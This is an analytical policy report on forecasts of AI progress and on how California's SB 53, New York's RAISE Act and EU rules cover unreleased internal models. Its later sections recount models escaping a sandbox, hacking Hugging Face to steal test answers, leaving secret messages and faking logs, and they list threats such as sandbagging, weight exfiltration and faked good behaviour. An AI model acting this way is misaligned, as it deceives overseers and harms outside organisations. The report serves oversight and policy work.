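OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, published the next day, called the general response underwhelming. It conceded that GPT-5 wasn't much better than other models on the market, but rejected the conclusion that AI progress was slowing.

Others accepted that conclusion. The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall" and quoted Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, who treated GPT-5 as the symbol of the attempt to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most mental work) by scaling models up, and said the attempt had failed. Thomas Wolf, chief scientific officer of Hugging Face, said people had expected something totally new and hadn't got it. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5* (2025) collects these reactions and argues against them.

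The evidence that officials drew the same conclusion is second-hand. The Financial Times cited unnamed analysts who said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had turned to spreading American chips and models worldwide. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, wrote that many people in Washington "who barely use AI" were asking what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. Neither account quotes an official. Mowshowitz worried that the government would be fooled, but noted that the White House adviser David Sacks had made the same argument since joining the administration, and that the administration's chip deals predated GPT-5. At most, the launch gave these officials a new argument for a policy they already had.

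Anyone could have used public models to check the claim that AI progress was slowing. GPT-5 scored only 3.2 points above o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but o3 had been available for less than four months. GPT-5 scored 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 14 months older. Many commentators had waited two years for a model called GPT-5, then judged progress over that whole period by the gain in the last four months. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought the gain between April 2024 and April 2025 alone was bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

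METR's time-horizon measurements also contradicted the story. METR had predicted that the length of tasks AI could complete would double every seven months, and CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows three public models, o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5, all ahead of that curve.

Mowshowitz argues that many users also judged GPT-5 by its quick version when they should have tried the slower one that reasons for longer. GPT-5 was a family of models with a "router" that selected which one answered each question, and the router was faulty at launch. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made the related point that progress looks faster to someone comparing successive slow, expensive models than to someone comparing successive cheap ones, and internal-only models are the most expensive.

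OpenAI had a stronger mathematical model that it wasn't selling. But it had announced that model's gold-medal score at the Olympiad less than three weeks before the launch, so commentators didn't need inside information to know about it. Keeping the model internal probably still made some difference, because trying a model is more persuasive than reading about one.

Later releases went against the claim that AI progress was slowing. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was again above METR's trend line, with a task length of 2 hours and 42 minutes. On FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

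People had made the opposite mistake in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1. Many concluded that China had caught up, although Mowshowitz considers r1 an ordinary good model that was well behind the frontier. Lack of access may have affected the comparison, because o3 was not yet on sale and r1's public competitor was the older o1. But it can't explain a misjudgement of r1 itself, since anyone could use r1.

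### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasts test this more broadly than one product launch does. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI progress with what several groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

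Todd's sources included an article he wrote in March 2025, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
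|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
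| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of the surveyed researchers) | September 2026 |

The ranking is less well supported than the general finding that people expected too little progress. Todd chose the questions, was one of the forecasters being scored, and did not score every group on the same questions with the same rule. Company leaders make vague public statements, which are harder to score than a percentage with a date.

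The misses are also correlated. In early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and that one surprise made most of the benchmark forecasts miss in the same direction. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

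Hidden models can explain little of Todd's forecasting error. He had expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, but models reached 94% in September 2026, more than three years early. Knowing about models four months ahead of the public ones would have closed only about a tenth of that gap. He attributes his mistakes to expecting too slow a trend and to misreading it, since a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

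In one clear case, secrecy misled forecasters. When LEAP asked its panel on 20 April 2026 how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year, the best published figure was 1.5 hours. The median answers ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anthropic had been using the model since February, so the panel had started from a figure about half the true one. Even Greenblatt, who followed public models closely, made an April guess for the best internal models that was more than an hour too low.

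### Whether company leaders knew more or hoped for more

Company leaders' forecasts might have come closer because they see unreleased models. If so, their employees should also expect faster progress than other experts do, but LEAP found no sign of this. It compared each pair of four groups (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists) on each question, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. This is a weak test of inside knowledge because only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and not all of them would have had access to unreleased models.

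Some outsiders also forecast well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were close on several other tests, but they expected 62% on a cybersecurity test where models reached 82%, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

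Most of these people had some experience in AI, but they had volunteered through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. That outlook probably helped them more than any secret information did. They did benefit from the results of one unreleased model, o3, but only because OpenAI had published them. They read in the survey that o3 had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

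*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress written outside the AI companies, predicted faster progress than occurred, much as company leaders did. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. It was still one of the more accurate forecasts Todd looked at.

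Selection explains much of the accuracy of AI leaders' forecasts. People who expect slow progress rarely start companies to build AGI, and those who run such companies have investors to persuade. When AI beats most forecasts, an optimistic group will score well even without inside knowledge. Optimism, unlike inside knowledge, also explains why some of the leaders' predictions overshot. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Knowledge of xAI's unreleased models should have made him more cautious.

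Inside knowledge probably helps with short-term forecasts. In March 2026, an Anthropic manager could have forecast METR's May figure better than almost anyone on the LEAP panel. But seeing models a few months early can't explain why predictions of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert expected AGI, under a demanding definition, around 2050, while several company leaders expected something like it before 2030. A fairer test would score leaders' forecasts of what models will do within three months, where access should help, separately from their forecasts of employment, where it should help much less.

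Superforecasters also made low forecasts about AI in an earlier tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants' 2022 forecasts underestimated AI progress, especially those of superforecasters. This may be because superforecasters rely on historical rates of change, which usually works well. By spring 2026 they had adjusted, and expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

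### What the public believes

The general public has adjusted much less. In LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025, the public expected less progress than experts on 71% of comparable questions and more on 21%. Only 6% of the public thought AI would master FrontierMath by the end of 2030, against 23% of experts. In its 2026 update, the institute asked people again how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their ratings by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20, but the public by only 0.07. All three groups had seen the same public releases in between, so secrecy can't explain their different reactions. These are forecasts, though, and someone can know what AI does today and still expect it to improve slowly.

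Opinion polls show much more alarm. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to give priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's own account (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A September 2026 Quinnipiac poll found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (cited by Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*).

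These figures are a poor guide to how well the public understands AI's capabilities, because a person can find AI's pace alarming with almost no idea of what the models can do. A truck driver interviewed for the AP story feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, and that fear doesn't depend on knowing what the latest models can do. The LEAP public forecast slower progress than the experts did and was also gloomier, with 42% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

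Usage surveys give some indication of what people have had a chance to see AI do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Someone who asks a chatbot for help every few months is unlikely to notice what an agent can do with a day-long software project. Frequent users may also misjudge AI's abilities if they always use a fast, cheap model.

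### What officials know

No published study appears to measure what legislators or officials know about current AI capabilities. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence Policies and Scientific Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (Tuvel, 2026), but it covers scientific expertise, and a legislator with a physics degree could easily be a year out of date on what AI models can do.

*An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never used AI or rarely used it. They included Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee ("Heavens no"), and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Others used it constantly, and Representative Don Beyer had gone back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. The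 article doesn't say how many politicians its reporters asked, so it can't show what share of Congress avoids AI.

If officials misjudge where AI stands, workplace rules may be part of the reason. Here & Now's *Congress wants to regulate AI. But lawmakers can barely use it* (2026) reports that senators are allowed to use only the most basic AI tools. They may therefore be unable to use some publicly sold models at work.

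Pallone's office replied that nobody needs to take heroin to know that it should be regulated. That is a fair answer on whether to regulate AI at all, but it works less well for rules that depend on what models can do, such as rules on which abilities should trigger a safety test. Senator Tim Kaine, who doesn't use AI intentionally, said he had read a lot about it, but his main experience of it was a tool that summarised email chains and often got them wrong. Other politicians mentioned the summaries that appear above Google results. People who never seek out AI still meet it, usually in a basic form built into another product, and may take that for the state of the art.

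A better study would give officials a list of specific tasks and ask whether any AI can do each one today. The list should include some tasks that publicly available models can do and others that can be done only by models a company has described but not released. Errors on the first group would show that officials overlook public products, and extra errors on the second would show how much limited access adds to their misjudgment. The study could not cover abilities that companies have kept secret unless a company agreed to help write the questions.

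## Using California's SB 53 to learn about internal models

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI companies to tell a state office about the risks they find in using their own models, including unreleased ones. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Outsiders learned very little about internal models from it in its first year. These reports are confidential, and the Act largely lets the companies decide what to include. State officials also concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the best-known accident involving an unreleased model, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

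### Who and what the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, so it can have duties long before it has a product. But most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

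Both thresholds can leave out internal models. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that better training methods could produce risky models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The revenue test matters more for a company that keeps all its models internal. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so it presumably earns far less than $500 million. Even if it trained a model above the computing threshold, it would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state risk summaries.

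Under the Act, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. In-house use therefore isn't deployment, and neither is giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A limited release probably counts as deployment. For example, the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to secure their own software, which goes beyond evaluating the model.

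A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The risk can come from developing, storing or using the model as well as from deploying it, so the definition covers in-house work. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

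- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report, is narrower than the name suggests. It covers four kinds of event:

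- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke the deception

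If a foreign state copied the weights of the country's strongest internal model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition unless someone got hurt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed this narrowing to actual harm among the late changes lawmakers made to answer the bill's opponents.

### Duties with and without a release

**The safety framework** is the public part of what a company must do for internal models. A large frontier developer must publish a document on how it manages catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The document must describe how the company handles risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. It must also describe the company's review before using a model "extensively internally" and how it protects unreleased weights. These requirements concern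 procedure, so a company can comply without mentioning any particular model.

**Internal-use summaries** are the only regular reports on unreleased models. They are a type of internal-use report, a company's written account of the risks from its own use of its models. Section 22757.12(d) requires a large frontier developer to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from such use. The developer files every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and sends to Cal OES in writing.

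Frontier developers of any size must report incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Act also protects certain employees who report dangers.

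SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must then publish basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain all of this. A company that substantially retrains an internal model every month doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it makes some version available to a third party.

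### Nine months in-house

Suppose a company above both thresholds gives its staff a new model on 1 January 2027 and puts it on sale nine months later. It files quarterly summaries with the state.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the state learns | What the public learns | What neither learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Staff start using the model | Nothing new | Nothing new; the framework is already online | That the model exists |
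| 31 March | The company files its first summary | The company's own view of the risks, if it has assessed them | Nothing | Test scores and uses, unless the summary includes them |
| May | The model escapes a test and breaks into another firm's servers; nobody is hurt | Probably nothing | Nothing, unless the company or its victim speaks up | Possibly, where the attack came from |
| 30 June | The company files its second summary | Possibly the break-in, if the company assessed what it meant for catastrophic risk | Nothing | Smaller escapes that the company didn't assess |
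| August | Outside evaluators test the model | Nothing | Nothing | The evaluators' findings |
| 1 October | The model goes on sale, a day after the third summary | What the public learns, plus the third summary | Summaries of the risk assessments and results, and the evaluators' part in them | When internal use began, unless a summary gave the date |

Until the end of March, the state has only public information. That delay matters little for a model that stays internal for nine months, but most recent leads have been shorter. If a company keeps each model internal for two months and starts using new ones at random points in the quarter, a third of them will be released before the next summary is due. A summary filed at the end of March 2026 would have reached Cal OES five weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began and a week before Anthropic announced the model publicly.

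Even the October report must include only the model's release date. It does not have to include the date employees got the model, which outsiders would need to measure the internal-public gap. Without that date, a reader could not tell whether the company had been using the model for nine months or nine days. If the company cancelled the launch and kept the model for its own research, the public would get no transparency report.

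### What "any assessment" requires

The clause covers "any" assessments a company has made, but the Act nowhere directly requires it to make one, so a company could file nothing. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that if a company has to report only what it assesses, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to assess less or not at all.

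The safety framework closes part of this loophole, because a large frontier developer must follow the framework it writes. If a company has promised to assess every model before wide internal use, it breaks the law by skipping one, and it must send the state a summary of each assessment it makes. A framework that left out internal risk altogether would be hard to defend, since the Act requires it to cover "assessing and managing" that risk.

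A thin framework would be much easier to defend. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A company might promise to assess its models only once a year, or to assess only those that staff use "extensively", a word the Act doesn't define. The company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So the Act obliges a company to assess its internal use, but only indirectly and roughly as much as the company has chosen to promise.

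Even a careful assessment may reveal little about what a model can do, because risk depends on safeguards as well as ability. Suppose one company's model can't write working attack code. Another company's model can break into most operating systems, but only 50 employees may use it and the company monitors every session. Both companies could honestly report that the catastrophic risk from internal use is low. The Act doesn't require a summary to include a model's name, its test scores, the date of first use or the number of users, so Cal OES might not be able to tell which company had the stronger model.

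Companies need not report abilities that pose no catastrophic risk as the Act defines it, such as being able to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Doubling the speed of a company's AI research doesn't by itself pose such a risk either, although anyone forecasting AI progress would badly want to know about it. A company could also leave out tests of what criminals might do with the model after its release, because those don't concern internal use. The public would see summaries of those tests at launch, possibly before Cal OES did.

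The summaries are most likely to be informative about hacking. A company whose model had Mythos Preview's hacking skills could hardly assess the danger of the model escaping without considering those skills, and it would risk a penalty if it told the state that the model was harmless. But the ban on misleading statements doesn't clearly require a company to volunteer details.

### Who can read the summaries

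Cal OES must limit access to the internal-use summaries to personnel with a specific need to know, and nobody can obtain them through a California Public Records Act request. SB 53 lets the office and the state Attorney General send incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not include internal-use summaries. Nothing in SB 53 expressly forbids sharing the summaries, so a federal official might argue that they have a need to know, but the office has no clear permission to share them.

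Lawmakers chose this arrangement deliberately. An earlier version of the bill applied its public disclosure rules to internal models, and the Assembly committee lists the switch to confidential summaries among the concessions to opponents. The California Legislature said it limited access to protect public safety. That is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, since an honest assessment might describe exactly how a model got around its monitoring, which would help thieves and rivals. But it is a poor reason to keep a summary from a federal security agency or to hide how many summaries arrive.

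The Act has separate rules for redacting the documents a company publishes. The company may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each cut and the reason for it, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A company has less need to redact a summary for Cal OES because it decides what to include, and the Act gives the office no power to demand the full assessment.

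From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It has to anonymise and combine the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. The report covers only incidents, so it won't include the internal-use summaries, even in aggregate. In the nine-month example, the January 2028 report would probably not count the break-in either.

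### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

An accident at OpenAI was the first serious test of SB 53's incident rules. The company was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. The models escaped their isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the hacking test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later.

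Mission Local reported that a deputy director of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena had examined that category's conditions and found it uncertain whether the incident met each one. The models had arguably deceived OpenAI by cheating, but they might just have used every means available. They were being tested at the time, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion.

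KQED gives a simpler explanation, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's text supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading, because it excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. The case for deception also became stronger after the hearing, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation in late August which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings don't settle whether the incident showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

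A developer has to make this judgment itself, within 15 days and often with incomplete facts. Arnold and Llerena object that the law expects the developer to already have the information that a report is meant to produce. A report might not have added much in this case, because OpenAI's voluntary account gave the public more than the state's form requires. The form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

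A low incident count in the first yearly report would be weak evidence that internal models are behaving well, because SB 53 did not cover several incidents that Mission Local describes. Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases of their AI systems getting into other organisations' computers, and Reuters tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

### Filings and enforcement up to December 2026

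The public does not know how many internal-use summaries companies have sent. The state's reporting page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts both summaries and incident reports through a secure portal but gives no totals. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, which examined the bill. At the August hearing, she said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Ordinary voters are unlikely to be able to tell either.

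Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. At their July 2026 revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $1 million about every five minutes. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine under that clause.

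Two disputes had become public by December, and neither is known to have led to a fine. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said that the wording of its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, was ambiguous. The watchdog could draw on a safety report that OpenAI had published on the model. Outsiders would find it very hard to make such a complaint about an internal-only model. The other dispute concerns an incident involving Hugging Face, and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation. Bonta could pursue OpenAI for breaking its own framework even if the incident was not reportable.

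Federal law could override SB 53 at any time. The Act does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Cal OES may also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August that the Trump administration was trying to stop states from acting alone, while Congress remained deadlocked. SB 53 was still law in December, when California politicians were proposing to extend it.

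In August, OpenAI had also urged California to extend its rules to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This proposal would have closely fitted the Hugging Face attack, but it would have added little information about models that caused no such incident.

Two bills announced on 7 December go further. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) would put outside auditors inside the companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). The other bill, from Bonta and Senator Josh Becker, would require independent checks of monthly safety reports from the five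 fastest-moving developers (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). Monthly reports would suit a two-month lead much better than quarterly ones.

### One office's view

The best case for SB 53 is that it gives California a legal basis for learning about internal models and can be strengthened later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written by a large group for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government can check what they say. The approach has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The report acknowledges that California needs better means of checking and more information about serious incidents. Its writers have some stake in the approach, because the lead writer also helped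 write the policy report that inspired the law and one contributor has since joined Cal OES.

The published frameworks help outsiders a little. In August 2026, OpenAI chose to announce that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). Because the Act requires large developers to publish how they define such thresholds, readers could look up what the announcement meant and what OpenAI had promised to do next. But they could not have learned from the framework alone that Astra had reached the threshold.

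The argument against SB 53 is that Cal OES can do little with the information it receives. The law gives it no power to delay a model or restrict its use, and Arnold and Llerena argue that the federal government will take the lead whenever an internal model threatens national security. They find it confusing that some states restrict the sharing of the reports most likely to reveal such a threat. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments, powers to investigate, and a way to pass reports to officials who can act on them.

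On the evidence up to December 2026, the critics are right about what the law has achieved. Voters can read developers' procedures, and security agencies have no clear right to the summaries. Cal OES may have learned something useful, but nobody outside the office can tell. Lawmakers could fix this last problem without exposing company secrets by requiring the yearly report to include the number of internal-use summaries each large developer has filed.

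## Writing an internal-use report under California, New York and EU rules

A useful internal-use report lets an official judge how capable a company's strongest model is, what staff use it for, and what would stop the model or an employee from doing serious harm. As of December 2026, no law clearly requires one. New York has largely copied the confidential quarterly summaries in California's SB 53, and the EU's rules may not cover a model that a company never sells. Two frameworks from April 2026 set out what companies should report. Either would give a regulator far more information than the laws require, but a company could follow them and still be vague about its model's abilities.

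### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The text on the New York State Senate website has the same computing and revenue thresholds and definition of "deploy" as SB 53, so in-house use again triggers no public report on a model. The duties on internal use are also nearly the same. Developers must publish a framework and send summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

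The New York office has more freedom than its Californian counterpart to use the summaries it receives. It can pass them to other government bodies, so a federal security agency could see them. The public can't obtain them through records requests, but from 2028 the office must write a yearly report, which can include anything it considers relevant to model safety, such as how many summaries each company sent. Developers need the office's agreement to file on a schedule other than every three months, whereas in California they can choose another reasonable schedule themselves.

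A large developer must also register before operating a frontier model in the state, giving its main owners and contact details. This gives officials a list of companies but not of models. The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company that sells a model nationwide will almost certainly meet that condition, but one that keeps a model on computers in California for staff there could argue that the Act doesn't cover the model.

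No company owes New York a summary yet. The new office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened registration on 10 November, and companies have until 1 January to register. The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week after registration opened, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending other states the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

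### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU has much stronger powers than New York but a weaker legal claim to regulate internal models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act applies to companies that place such a model on the EU market or put an AI system into service there, which can include supplying the system for their own use.

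Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls the question open but argues that the Act does apply, unless the company developed the model and uses it solely for scientific research and development. That exception could be large, because AI research is one of the main uses of internal models. The question became more pressing after OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

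The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before placing a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also justify accepting the remaining risks and outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. Signatories publish a shortened version only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

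A Model Report can contain a good account of internal use, but the AI Office receives it when the company releases the model. If a company keeps a model in-house for nine months before selling it, the AI Office may wait nearly nine months for the report, and if the company never sells the model, the office may never receive one. The Code tells signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, in practice the full process runs at major deployment decisions such as a new release.

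The EU has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The European Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 500 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

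### When a new report is due

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a guide in April 2026 to writing one kind of report that would suit all three sets of rules. The guide, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Delaney and colleagues, goes beyond the legal minimum in several places. A company works out whether it owes a report by answering three questions:

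1. Is the system riskier than anything the company has released? It may be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have gone through a new kind of training that makes its aims harder to check. Fixing a bug or adding one tool doesn't count.
2. Has the company's last safety case stopped holding? A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If the company has none, or if the risk has risen, it sends the regulator a new or updated one within 14 days. A serious, unforeseen incident has the same effect.
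3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the company files a routine one. This catches small changes that have added up.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to produce a report on Mythos Preview by 10 March 2026, two weeks after internal use began. That is three weeks before a quarterly summary would have been due and four weeks before the public announcement. In 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed that developers go further and prepare a system card before internal use starts, for the staff who will use the model and selected government bodies.

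### Misbehaving models and rogue employees

The guide divides the danger into two "threat vectors". The first is a model that misbehaves on its own initiative, for example by deliberately doing badly on a safety test, copying its own weights out of the company or sabotaging the training of its successor. The second is an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or alters a model, perhaps for a foreign government. For both, the company has to present evidence on three risk factors:

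- **Means** are the abilities needed to do harm. For a model, the evidence includes test scores and signs that it can hide its reasoning. For an employee, it is how much more help the internal model gives with, say, a biological weapon than public models do.
- **Motive** is the inclination to do harm. Researchers can test a model with "honeypots", which are situations where it appears to have an unobserved chance to misbehave. For employees, the company reports on background checks and security violations.
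- **Opportunity** depends on permissions, monitoring and other controls, and on whether they hold up when someone attacks them.

Delaney and colleagues expect safety arguments based on a lack of means to fail first, because models keep improving. They think motive will matter most in the long run, which is a problem because models sometimes fake good behaviour. They therefore want to require evidence on all three factors, so that one mistake doesn't invalidate the whole argument. They also want companies to present the best case against their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out.

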